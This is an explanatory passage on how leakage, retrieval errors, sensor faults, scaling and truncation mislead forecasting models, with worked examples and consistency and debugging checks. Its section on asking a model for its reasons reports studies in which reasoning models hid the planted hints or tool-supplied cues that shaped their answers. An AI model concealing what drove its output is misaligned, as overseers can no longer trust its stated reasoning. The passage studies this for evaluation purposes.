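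*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes a more careful comparison of questions settled before and after a model's training cutoff, using the forecasts people made at the time to adjust for differences in difficulty. If a model does much better on the earlier questions than their difficulty would predict, leakage is a likely cause. The method must also adjust for legitimate knowledge, since a model knows more about the background to events close to its cutoff. It is meant to estimate how much leakage improved the results of the whole backtest, with a margin of error, so it doesn't have to identify which answers leaked.

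### News that makes a forecast worse

Even news from before the forecast date can lead a model astray. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions about events in 2025, with 25 questions in each of six categories. The models answered once without news and once with up to ten short extracts from articles. The researchers deleted any extract that they found to be from after the question's date. These are the average accuracies of the four models:

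| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from about 64% to 62%. Each category had only 25 questions, so one answer changes a model's score by 4 percentage points, and the smaller differences may be chance. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, from 68% to 40% on entertainment, a difference of seven questions. GPT-5 got one more entertainment question right with news than without.

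One question asked whether applications for MATS would open in March. The correct answer was yes. Without news articles, the model assumed that MATS was an academic programme that usually opened in March, and gave "yes" a probability of 0.58. The news search mostly found articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. Given those articles, the model made its forecast about the trucking show instead, and gave "yes" only 0.35.

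Another question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 two days later. Headlines about the index nearing 6,000 raised the model's probability from 0.34 to 0.54, but the index did not reach 6,050. Karkar and Chopra describe this as overreacting to recent news. That may be right, but 0.54 is close to even, and a single outcome can't show that the forecast was bad. The MATS example is more convincing because the error is visible in the model's reasoning.

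Other evidence shows that news usually helps. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 prediction-market events that came after the models' training data. The models could search an archive of 18.8 million dated articles, read whole articles and run calculations. These tools improved the Brier scores of all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 0.650 to 0.554, which was still worse than the market's 0.498. (These scores add up the errors over several possible outcomes, so they are higher than those for yes-or-no questions.) From one forecast date to the next, scores improved about ten times as much when a lot of new evidence had appeared as when little had, as expected if the models were using the news.

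Differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. A model that can choose its own searches may notice that it has found a trucking show and search again, but Karkar and Chopra used the question text as the search query and gave the model only extracts. Ye and colleagues also kept only events for which their archive had enough relevant evidence, which made news more likely to help.

### Right in a backtest, wrong about the future

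A model can be right in a backtest without any foresight if the outcome was in its training data or can be deduced from the date of the test. Its live forecasts have to rely on forecasting ability instead. They may still be reasonable, but the backtest didn't measure that ability.

A cue from how people wrote the questions can do more harm. Suppose a model learns from a news-based dataset that very specific questions usually have the answer "yes", and gives each one a probability of 0.9. If 90% of those events happened, its average Brier score in the backtest is 0.09. In real use, perhaps 1% of such events happen, and the same forecasts score about 0.80. A forecaster who gave each event a probability of 0.01 would score about 0.01.

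A model can also forecast accurately without much insight by copying people. Questions from forecasting websites often attract public predictions for years before anyone knows the answer, and these predictions may be in the model's training data or search results. A model that repeats them will match the human forecasters, and this can work in live use too, as long as people keep making predictions. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring what the model adds by showing it the human forecast and testing whether it can do better.

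A model can also come first in a backtest by luck, because many of the questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin toss that decides whether a series of other coins will land heads two thirds or one third of the time. They use the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so values closer to zero are better. A forecaster who always gives heads a probability of two thirds averages −0.64 if the hidden coin favours heads and −0.87 if it doesn't, or about −0.75 overall. One who always gives heads a half averages −0.69 either way. This second forecaster does better in the long run but will usually lose any single contest to someone who guessed the hidden coin correctly.

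In a backtest that starts in September 2024, the answers to many questions about 2025 depend on the American presidential election. A model that treated one result as certain, and by luck correctly guessed the winner, could beat a better forecaster on all of those questions. Adding more questions from the same year wouldn't solve this, because they would depend on the same election. Researchers need several test periods, each with its own forecast date, so that a model has to guess a different event correctly each time.

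## Numerical forecasts that follow gaps, faults and scaling

Models that forecast electricity demand, traffic or air quality usually receive a series of past readings instead of a question in words. Artifacts in these readings come from the sensors and from preprocessing. If a sensor fails and software fills the gap with zeros, the model still returns a number with a range around it.

### From a window of readings to an interval

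A forecasting model takes as input a window, the most recent stretch of readings. For each future step, the model returns a central forecast and an interval, such as a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time. Many recent models are each pretrained on series from many fields, and users apply them to new series without further training.

One series may count thousands of passengers and another may record fractions of a volt, so software usually scales each window before the model receives it:

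scaled reading = (reading − mean of the window) / standard deviation of the window

The standard deviation measures how far readings typically lie from their mean. The model forecasts in scaled units, and the software converts the result back by multiplying by the standard deviation and adding the mean.

Ahmed, Krompaß and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization*, trained four forecasters with and without scaling. Scaling cut the average error on datasets left out of training from 9.38 to 1.02, measured relative to a simple reference forecast. Developers can therefore hardly do without scaling, but it makes every forecast depend on two numbers that a fault in the input can distort.

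### Five missing readings filled with zero

Suppose a window should hold twenty readings of 100, but the last five are missing and software fills them in with zeros. The mean becomes 75 and the standard deviation 43.3. After scaling, the real readings become 0.58 and the zeros become −1.73, so the window looks like a steady series that has just collapsed.

The simplest forecast repeats the last value, which here is −1.73 in scaled units. In the original units, that is 75 − 1.73 × 43.3, or zero.

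An interval doesn't necessarily help. One simple method bases it on past changes between consecutive readings. Of the 19 changes in the window, 18 are zero and one is a drop of 100, so the typical change (the square root of the average squared change) is 22.9. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side of the forecast, from −45 to 45, and the true value of 100 is well outside it. The last five readings are all the same, so an interval based only on them would run from zero to zero.

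A forecast of zero would be reasonable if the machine had really stopped, but a zero reading alone doesn't show whether it did. Huang and Chang (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, used traffic datasets with different conventions. A zero means that the reading is unavailable in METR-LA, but it can mean that no cars passed in LargeST. Solar panels produce nothing at night, but a failed meter can record the same zeros at noon.

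### A frozen sensor

A frozen sensor keeps repeating one reading. If it repeats 100 for the whole window, the standard deviation is zero and the scaling formula divides by zero. Software therefore adds a small constant, ε, to the variance (the square of the standard deviation), as in the formula that Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya (2026) give in *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?*:

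scaled reading = (reading − mean) / √(variance + ε)

Every scaled reading is now zero. To convert the forecast back, the software multiplies by √ε, which is about 0.003 if ε is 0.00001. Suppose the model returns a wide 80% interval, from −1.28 to 1.28 in scaled units. The user receives an interval from 99.996 to 100.004. The conversion removed almost all the uncertainty, so the next value looks almost certain to be 100.

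The same interval would be fine for a process that really is steady. If the sensor froze only halfway through the window, the earlier readings would keep the standard deviation above zero, so the interval would shrink less.

Training can make the problem worse. When a large change follows a flat window, dividing by the window's tiny standard deviation produces an enormous scaled target. Ahmed, Krompaß and colleagues therefore discarded scaled values above 10 for two of their models. This is a sensible way to keep training stable, but it probably also removes many of the examples from which a model could learn that a flat line may end abruptly.

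### TS-Fault

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasters on six public datasets about energy, electricity use and weather, using four kinds of planted fault, each at five levels of severity.

| Fault | Change to the input | Median rise in error |
|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | A brief spike, burst or shift appears, with its timing distorted | 3.7% |
| Dependency fracture | Related series react to a shared event with the wrong delay, strength or direction | 0.1% |
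| Regime change with gaps | The trend, cycle or volatility changes, and blocks of readings go missing around the change | about 18,000% |
| Cascading failure | A drifting, saturated, coarse or stuck sensor distorts related series, which then lose readings | about 1,400% |

A fault in an uneventful stretch may hardly affect a forecast, so the researchers scored every stretch of the window for importance and chose from the highest-scoring ones. A stretch scored highly if it contained a change of pattern, lay near the peak or trough of a cycle, or varied a lot. They also hid each stretch from a reference model and measured how much the model's forecast changed.

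Each forecaster received 336 readings and predicted the next 96, once from the clean window and once from the faulted one. The researchers compared both forecasts with the true future, which they left unaltered. Their robustness ratio is:

robustness ratio = squared error with the fault / squared error without it

A ratio of 1 means the fault made no difference. The table shows seven of the models, with errors averaged over all the faults. "Repeat last value" is the rule from the zero-fill example, and TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai are pretrained models. The ratios are averages over the six datasets, so dividing one error column by the other gives different numbers.

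| Model | Clean error | Error with faults | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.59 | 54.6 |
| Repeat last value | 1.238 | 129.5 | 105.7 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.16 | 272.3 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 365.6 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 512.5 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555.2 |

The paper describes its pretrained models as the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile. By squared error, the accuracy claim fits only TimesFM, which ranked second of the 21 models, while Chronos ranked 11th and Moirai 13th. The fragility claim holds for average error and for the ratio, where these three were the worst, but a few extreme cases dominate those averages. When the researchers instead ranked the models by median rise in error, iTransformer came last, TimesFM 18th and Moirai 10th.

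Zhao and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that pretrained models rely on learned expectations about cycles and smoothness, and can't recover when a fault breaks those patterns. That can't be the whole explanation, because repeating the last value requires no learned expectations, yet its error with faults was only 15% to 22% lower than the pretrained models' errors. Most of the damage may come from following the faulted window. The other neural networks had trained on each dataset and could have learned its usual level, whereas a pretrained model had only the faulted readings. If it also scales by the window's mean and spread, a fault that inflates those numbers also inflates the forecast.

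The LSTM, an older design that processes readings one after another, keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, which limits how far its output can move. This could explain much of its robustness, although the researchers attribute the robustness to smoothing. It ranked only 14th in accuracy on clean data, so it may also have used less of the information in the window.

The ratio can mislead because a small clean error inflates it. On the electricity dataset, TimesFM had a faulted error of 214 and a ratio of 2,090. Repeating the last value had a faulted error of 171 and a ratio of 85, mainly because its clean error was about 20 times as large. The researchers acknowledge this and also report the absolute rise in error, which was again largest for the pretrained models. But the problem complicates one of their main findings, a correlation of −0.54 between the rankings for clean accuracy and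 robustness, because the robustness ranking also divides by clean error and so penalizes accurate models.

The test scores forecasts against the unaltered future. In the regime-change fault, the input shows a new trend but the true future continues the old one. A model that extended the new trend would therefore score very badly, even though its forecast would be right if the change were real. The faults are also artificial, and Zhao and colleagues leave testing on real incidents to later work.

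### Interval width on clean data

TS-Fault measures error, but a forecaster that makes large errors could still indicate high uncertainty by returning wide prediction intervals. In *Beyond Accuracy: Are Time Series Foundation Models Well-Calibrated?*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the intervals of five pretrained models, including versions of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, on six datasets without planted faults.

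Each model gave nine values for every future step. The true reading should fall at or below the first value 10% of the time, at or below the second 20% of the time, and so on up to 90%. The researchers calculated the difference between the intended and actual share at each level and averaged the nine differences. An average of zero is perfect, and 0.5 is the worst possible.

The pretrained models scored close to 0.05 or better on every dataset except monthly patent counts, where all models did badly. They were better calibrated than two older methods, ARIMA and N-BEATS, whose intervals tended to be too wide. This is probably because their training directly penalises misplaced levels, while image classifiers are trained only to get the class right.

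Forecasts far into the future were less reliable. Some models predict a limited number of steps at a time, add those predictions to the input window as if they were readings, and repeat. All the models that worked this way were overconfident in long forecasts. With one method and short steps, the share of true values that fell within the intervals was often at least 15 percentage points too low. Drawing many random continuations from the model's forecasts worked better, because the continuations spread out and preserved some of the uncertainty.

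Adler and colleagues leave the effect of changing conditions to later research, so their results don't show how the intervals behave when a sensor fails.

### Interval width after a gap

Filling a gap with a single value, like feeding a forecast back into the window, gives a guess the same status as a measurement. In *Predictive Uncertainty in Short-Term PV Forecasting under Missing Data*, Pashmchi, Benoit and Kanagawa (2026) tested this on hourly solar power data from industrial sites in Serbia. They removed several whole weeks, about 29.5% of the power readings, and found that filling each gap once produced intervals that were too narrow.

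Their remedy, multiple imputation, fills every gap several times. For each missing hour, it draws a power reading at random from past hours with similar sunlight. The researchers train a model and make a forecast with each completed version of the data, then combine the B results with a formula called Rubin's rule:

total variance = average variance within the forecasts + (1 + 1/B) × variance between the forecasts

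Suppose five versions give forecasts of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, each with a variance of 25. The variance between the forecasts is 62.5, so the total variance is 25 + 1.2 × 62.5, or 100. The standard deviation is therefore 10, compared with 5 for a single filling, so the interval is twice as wide. In the solar experiment, the wider intervals were better calibrated, and the central forecasts were about as accurate as before.

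Huang and Chang used a small neural network and set the width of its 90% intervals using separate data. They measured coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the interval, after real outages.

| Dataset | Coverage, all forecasts | Coverage after more than 12 missing readings |
|---|---|---|
| METR-LA (traffic) | 0.893 | 0.864 |
| AQI-437 (air quality) | 0.919 | 0.793 |
| AQI-36 (air quality) | 0.918 | 0.575 |

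On AQI-36, the intervals had slightly above 90% coverage overall, but after a long gap they missed the true value more than 40% of the time. Long gaps are rare, so the overall figure hides this problem. These figures don't show whether the intervals became narrower or the central forecasts became worse.

Outages also make forecasts harder to check, because a sensor that is down when the forecast is made is often still down when the true value is due. In METR-LA, only 7.6% of forecasts after a long gap (123,099 of 1,618,824) had a true reading to compare with. Coverage could therefore be anywhere from about 7%, if every unscored interval missed, to about 99%, if every one was right. Huang and Chang also ran 30 stricter statistical checks that allow for related errors among sensors. None could establish whether coverage was adequate, as 26 were inconclusive and four had no readings to score.

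Some disturbances widen intervals instead. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared Google's TimesFM-3 with classical methods on nine kinds of simulated series, one of which contained a structural break, a sudden lasting change. The break raised the classical methods' estimate of the variance, so their 80% intervals became very wide and contained the true value at least 96.6% of the time. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained the true value 83% to 89% of the time, closer to the intended 80%. Its average coverage for each length of series was between 80.2% and 83.4%, but its coverage across all the scenarios ranged from 58.3% to 92.1%.

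Real data show a similar pattern. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) uses daily bike rentals to illustrate that prediction intervals from Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5 can have the right coverage on average but be unreliable during particular periods.

### Future values in the past

Preprocessing can also make a forecaster look much better than it is. Researchers often smooth a series, or decompose it into slow and fast components, before splitting it into training and test periods. Many of these methods calculate each point from readings on both sides of it, so later readings affect earlier points.

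A three-point moving average replaces each reading with the average of itself and its two neighbours. For the readings 10, 10, 10 and 40, the third smoothed value is (10 + 10 + 40) / 3 = 20. A model given the first three readings and this smoothed value can calculate the fourth reading exactly, as 3 × 20 − 10 − 10 = 40, even though nothing in its input is dated later than the third reading.

Jiang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction*, measured the effect on six datasets, including wave height, wind speed and solar power. They gave an LSTM the original readings together with components from one of three decomposition methods. When they decomposed the whole series at once, errors fell sharply, by 91.4% for wave height with singular spectrum analysis. When they repeated the decomposition before each forecast, using only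 earlier readings, the LSTM did slightly worse than with no components.

The leak also falsely improved the results of two other kinds of network, including a simple one with no built-in way of handling time. Most of the false improvement came from the fastest component, which contains the small rises and falls just ahead. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the mistake has affected many published results, but they did not count them. Other decomposition methods might behave differently.

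Scaling can leak information in the same way. To save computation, developers train some models to predict every part of a window from the parts before it. If the software scales the window by its overall mean, early readings that are unusually low after scaling imply that higher ones follow. Vilhes and colleagues compared this approach with alternatives that calculate the mean and spread from earlier readings only, or from the start of the window. Scaling by the whole window gave the lowest training error, but two of the alternatives gave the best forecasts on test data.

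### One planted point

A cue can be as small as a single reading. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, trained a neural network to sort recordings of movements into two classes. When they trained it again with a spike added at the first point of every training example in one class, accuracy on the unchanged test recordings fell from 90% to 49%, about what guessing would achieve.

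The second network had learned the spike as a shortcut, although the other 149 points of each recording still contained the information the first network had used. The same change clearly affected 24 of the 40 datasets tested. A data logger that produces a brief surge when it starts could have this effect if one class of recordings came mostly from that logger.

To find such cues, the researchers calculate each point's average effect on the training error for a class, then divide the largest effect by the total for all points. Adding the spike raised this share from 0.04 to 0.22 for the affected class of movements. A threshold of 0.15 flagged 19 of the 24 altered classes and none of the original datasets. The test covers only planted spikes at one position, and a cue spread over many readings would not produce a single large value.

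### Flags, observed-only scaling and planted faults

The most direct remedy for gaps is to leave them unfilled. *Falcon-X* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pretrained model whose software calculates the mean and standard deviation from observed readings only. The software also gives the model a mask, a second series that marks each reading as present or missing.

In the zero-fill example, this corrects the mean from 75 to 100. But the fifteen observed readings are identical, so the standard deviation is now zero, and scaling alone would produce the same tiny interval as for the frozen sensor. The mask marks five readings as missing, but it can't restore the width lost in converting back to ordinary units. A minimum standard deviation, based on how much the series usually varies, would help, but it would make intervals needlessly wide for series that really are steady.

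Scaling on observed values can discard information in other ways. In *Tiny-TSM*, Birkel (2025) gives the example of a series that rises in a straight line, where each reading is scaled by the mean and spread of all readings so far. The scaled series soon becomes constant, at about 1.73 for a line starting from zero, however steep the rise. Birkel's model therefore also receives two numbers at each step that describe how the mean and spread have just changed.

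A missing-data flag works only if somebody knows that a reading is missing. A frozen or drifting sensor sends ordinary-looking numbers, so the flag marks them as present. Multiple imputation has the same limit and also multiplies the training and forecasting work. The solar version needs sunlight readings from the hours when the power meter was down.

Developers can cover some of these cases with fault injection, which means planting faults in the training data so the model learns to forecast despite them. Birkel trained on synthetic series with missing values, outliers and random spikes. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) cautions that whether altered training data are valid depends on the task and the data. If a model learns to ignore every sudden drop to zero, it will handle failed sensors better but respond more slowly when a factory shuts down. A model may also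 fail on faults that nobody planted, much as the image models that learned to decline blank pictures still accepted wrong ones.

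## How to check one confident output

Researchers usually run these tests on hundreds or thousands of examples. A user with one surprising output can run small versions of them if they can run the model again. It makes sense to read the input first, because that is the easiest check and is sometimes enough.

### A forecast of 0.97 about a truncated question

In an invented example, a company uses a language model to forecast legislation, and an analyst asks whether a water-pricing bill will pass by June 30. The model gives a probability of 0.97, which surprises the analyst because the bill is still in committee.

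For each forecast, the company's software combines a short title ("Will the bill pass by June 30?"), a paragraph of criteria and some recent headlines. The criteria name the bill and define passing as approval by both chambers. If the combined text is too long, the software cuts it.

The analyst first reads the exact text that the model received, because preprocessing may have made it different from the version on the analyst's screen. The saved input contains the title and one headline, "Housing bill clears last hurdle before final vote". Truncation removed the criteria, so nothing in the input mentions water.

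This shows that the model couldn't have applied the criteria, but it doesn't explain the 0.97. The model may have made a sensible forecast about the housing bill, it may give a high probability to any question of this kind, or it may have reacted to the optimistic headline. An analyst who only needs a forecast can restore the criteria and run the question again. The remaining checks are useful when the analyst wants to know how the fault affects answers, or when the input looks complete but the answer still seems wrong.

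Before running any tests, the analyst writes down what should and should not change the answer, because almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards. If the question is about a bill with a deadline, a different bill, a different deadline or a reversed question should change the answer, but news about an unrelated bill should not. For other inputs, the list might include the order of the options (a swap test), the stated date in a backtest (a fake date test) or the presence of an image.

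The analyst then edits the saved input in three ways.

| Input | Forecast | Expected if the model is answering the question |
|---|---|---|
| As saved | 0.97 | – |
| Title removed | 0.96 | Much lower, or no forecast |
| Title reversed: "Will the bill fail to pass by June 30?" | 0.95 | About 0.03 |
| Title kept, headline replaced with one about a museum | 0.40 | 0.97 |

Removing the title hardly changed the forecast, so the model didn't need the title to produce a high number. However, it may have guessed the question, since "Will it pass?" is easy to guess from a headline about a final vote. Balepur and colleagues found that models can guess a question from its answer options alone.

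Reversing the title tests this explanation. If the model had been making a sensible forecast about the housing bill, its output would have dropped to about 0.03. A result of 0.95 therefore rules out a consistent judgement about either bill, unless the model overlooked the word "fail".

Replacing the housing headline lowered the forecast from 0.97 to 0.40. This rules out a general tendency to give high probabilities, which would have kept the forecast near 0.97. The headline had raised the odds almost fiftyfold, although it had nothing to do with the water bill. The 0.40 isn't a usable forecast either, because the criteria are still missing.

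### Writing a fair reversal

The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, illustrate this by asking whether over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035 and whether half or less will be, which together cover every possibility. "Will parliament reject the bill by June 30?" would not be the opposite of the analyst's question, because the bill could still be pending then.

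Using forecasts that break this rule as betting prices would lose money. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the bill passes and another pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who bought both at the model's prices, $0.97 and $0.95, would spend $1.92 and get back $1 whether or not the bill passed.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this guaranteed profit into a measure of inconsistency. If p is the forecast for the event and q the forecast for its opposite, then:

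violation = −2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The violation is zero when p and q add up to 1. Small discrepancies are normal, so the researchers count a pair as failed only when the violation reaches 0.01, as it does for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. The analyst's pair has a violation of 1.89. The same discrepancy produces a larger violation when a forecast is near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss the correct total by 0.1, but their violation is more than five times as large as for 0.5 and 0.6.

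In tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of reversals of questions from forecasting websites and 52% of reversals of questions written from news. It failed about as often on tests that only reworded the question (56% and 53%, respectively). Many of the failed reversals may therefore reflect general instability, so the analyst should also try a paraphrase of the original title.

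Imel and Qi (2026) tested three small open-weight models in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* and found that reversing a statement produced discrepancies two to ten times as large as paraphrasing it did. Difficulty with the word "not" can't fully explain this, because their main test described both outcomes positively, as in "the token is red" and "the token is blue". Adding an explicit "not" made two of the models less consistent and the third more consistent.

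Changing the deadline avoids negation. A bill that passes by June 30 has also passed by December 31, so the later deadline must get at least as high a probability. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) uses a similar pair, in which a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote can't be lower than the chance of winning by at least 5%.

The result also depends on how software obtains the probability. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked models whether each of 480 labels applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and the language model Qwen3.8-27B. They either asked Qwen to write a probability or read the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next word.

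| System | Both answers on the same side of 0.5 (95% interval) | Average distance of the total from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.7% (4.6–9.0%) | 0.064 |
| Qwen, written probability | 11.9% (9.2–14.8%) | 0.122 |
| Qwen, next-word probability | 41.7% (36.7–46.5%) | 0.293 |

When Qwen failed, it usually rejected both statements if the probabilities came from its next-word predictions, and usually accepted both if it wrote the probabilities out. A test should therefore get the probability the same way the system in use does.

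### Fifty reversed pairs

One failed reversal doesn't show how often a system fails. To estimate that, the analyst can pick 50 questions at random from ordinary use, reverse each one and run both versions. A pair fails if both forecasts are above 0.5 or both are below it. Choosing only suspicious forecasts would overestimate the failure rate.

Suppose 9 of the 50 pairs fail, or 18%. Another 50 questions would probably give a different figure, so the analyst needs a range. A standard choice is the Wilson interval, where p is the share that failed, n is the number of pairs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

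interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval for 9 failures in 50 pairs is 9.8% to 30.8%. For 90 failures in 500 pairs, it is 14.9% to 21.6%. If none of the 50 pairs fail, it is 0% to 7.1%, so the true rate could still be as high as about one in 14.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 50 questions cover only ten bills, one badly handled bill could cause five failures, and the interval will be too narrow. Li and colleagues had three pairs for each text, so they used a bootstrap that kept each text's pairs together. It draws whole texts at random, with repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

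As in a swap test, the analyst should run each version several times and compare the averages. Imel and Qi give the example of a model that returns 0.2 or 0.8 at random for both a question and its reverse. Both averages are 0.5, so they add up to 1, but half of the single-run pairs would not. When Li and colleagues asked Jev the same question twice, however, its answers differed by only 0.012 on average, so random variation explains little of its inconsistency.

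The share of failures also doesn't measure how large the errors are. Forecasts of 0.51 and 0.52 count as a failure, while 0.97 and 0.45 pass even though they add up to 1.42. The average absolute distance of the sum from 1 is therefore worth recording too. On 48 real fact-checking claims, this average was 0.33 for one of Imel and Qi's models, but only 0.19 when errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

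To judge a repair, the analyst should rerun the same pairs and look at those whose result changed. Suppose failures fall from 9 to 3 because seven pairs stop failing and one that had passed now fails. If the repair had no effect, each of the eight changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as seven to one would happen about 7% of the time. The repair looks promising, but 50 pairs are too few to be sure.

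Running many tests at once produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of flagging a sound system, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, which Eliseev and Seleznev applied to p-values in their fake date tests, also works for intervals. Each test gets a 99.75% interval instead of a 95% one, which widens the range for 9 failures in 50 to between 7% and 39%.

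### What a passed test leaves open

A model can pass every reversal test if it returns 0.5 for every question, or if it makes a careful forecast about the wrong bill. If the analyst's model had returned 0.97 for the original title and 0.03 for the reversed one, it would have passed while still forecasting the housing bill. Only checking the saved input or changing the headline could have revealed the mistake.

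Averaging can force consistency, as it can with option order. Imel and Qi average each forecast with one minus the reversed forecast. In the invented example, this gives (0.97 + 0.05) / 2, or 0.51. That is less misleading than 0.97, but it looks like an uncertain forecast about the water bill, which the model never received.

How well consistency predicts accuracy also depends on the check and the set of questions. Among the forecasters Paleka and colleagues tested, those with fewer failed reversals tended to have better Brier scores on questions from forecasting websites (a correlation of 0.60), but not on the news questions (−0.36). Checks that combine conditional probabilities predicted Brier scores better, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. Adjusting a model's forecasts to pass some checks did not reliably improve its accuracy.

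An altered input, such as a hypothesis without its premise, may also be unfamiliar to the model. The 0.96 may therefore reflect only how the model handles a headline without a question, and doesn't prove that the model ignored the question's title when it was included. Artificial questions can be just as odd. Paleka and colleagues filtered out combinations such as SpaceX's value in 2030, given a rise in Sri Lankan rice production by 2040.

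Replacing part of the input with a realistic alternative is usually better than deleting it. The analyst could try several replacement headlines of similar length and style, so that the result doesn't depend on any one of them. The analyst should edit the final input, after truncation, because if the original text is edited, the software may cut it in a different place, which would change two things at once.

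### Asking the model for its reasons

If asked why it returned 0.97, the model generates its explanation from the same faulty input. A reasonable-sounding explanation, for example that the bill has broad support and has cleared its main hurdles, therefore doesn't show that the score is right. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable differences between models' written reasoning about missing images and their reasoning about real ones.

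Researchers test such reasoning by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training had made models use hints more, they mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

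Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before and a leaked answer key, and all pointed to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if it was followed by the model switching to that option. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text.

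The models acknowledged 69.7% of these hints overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints from leaked answer keys but 35.5% of those about a supposed earlier answer. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints, and the model and the judging method may also have changed.

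The measured rate depends heavily on the judging method. Young's main judge was a language model that decided whether the answer depended on the hint. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases before consulting other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For the professor's opinion, the main judge gave 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3%.

Users who see only the final answer get less information than those who also see the reasoning. A simple keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

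The headline in the invented example came from the company's software, not the analyst. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of a cue matters. They gave 15 open-weight models the same text about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool.

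When an answer matched the preference, all 15 models were less likely to say in their reasoning that they had tailored it if the information came from a tool rather than a message, or if they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. The study measured only what models disclosed, so it does not show whether the information caused each answer.

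If the reasoning mentions the housing bill, the analyst has a useful lead, but the headline may have determined the forecast even if the reasoning doesn't mention the bill.

An analyst can test a model's explanation of a forecast by asking what would lower the forecast, making that change and running the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in a similar way. Each model classified a text, tried to edit it just enough to change its own answer, and then classified the edited version. The share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking a model to identify its reasons first made the edits look more sensible to people, but did not reliably make them more likely to change the answer.

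### Checks in a running system

The company could have prevented the false forecast by checking the input before it reached the model. Software can confirm that the title, deadline and criteria are present, but it must do this after truncation, because the original text was complete. If the input is too long, the software could also cut headlines before criteria. Checking that every part is present wouldn't detect the wrong headline, so the software should also compare the bill's name in the criteria with the names in the news.

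If something is missing from the input, the system should abstain and report the reason, for example "no forecast: criteria missing". Having software make this decision is safer than relying on the model to decline, since models rarely declined in several of the earlier tests. The output format must also allow abstentions, because a field that accepts only numbers from 0 to 1 forces a forecast. Programs that use the output should treat an abstention as a missing value rather than convert it to 0 or 0.5. The company should also count how often the system rejects valid inputs.

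The analyst could investigate the 0.97 only because the company had saved the final input. A useful log contains the exact text or image after preprocessing, the output, the model version and the settings. If the inputs contain personal data, the company may want to restrict access to them and delete them after a fixed period. It can keep a digital fingerprint of each input (a short code calculated from the file) for longer. The fingerprint can't show what the model received, but if many different questions have the same fingerprint, something has probably replaced their content.

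The last safeguard is an alarm that goes off when outputs stop varying with the input's content. Asadi and colleagues suggest using the absent-image comparison as this alarm for image models. For the bill forecaster, the company could run a fixed set of reversed pairs every day and check that the two forecasts in each pair stay far apart. The set should include inputs close to the length limit, where truncation is most likely.

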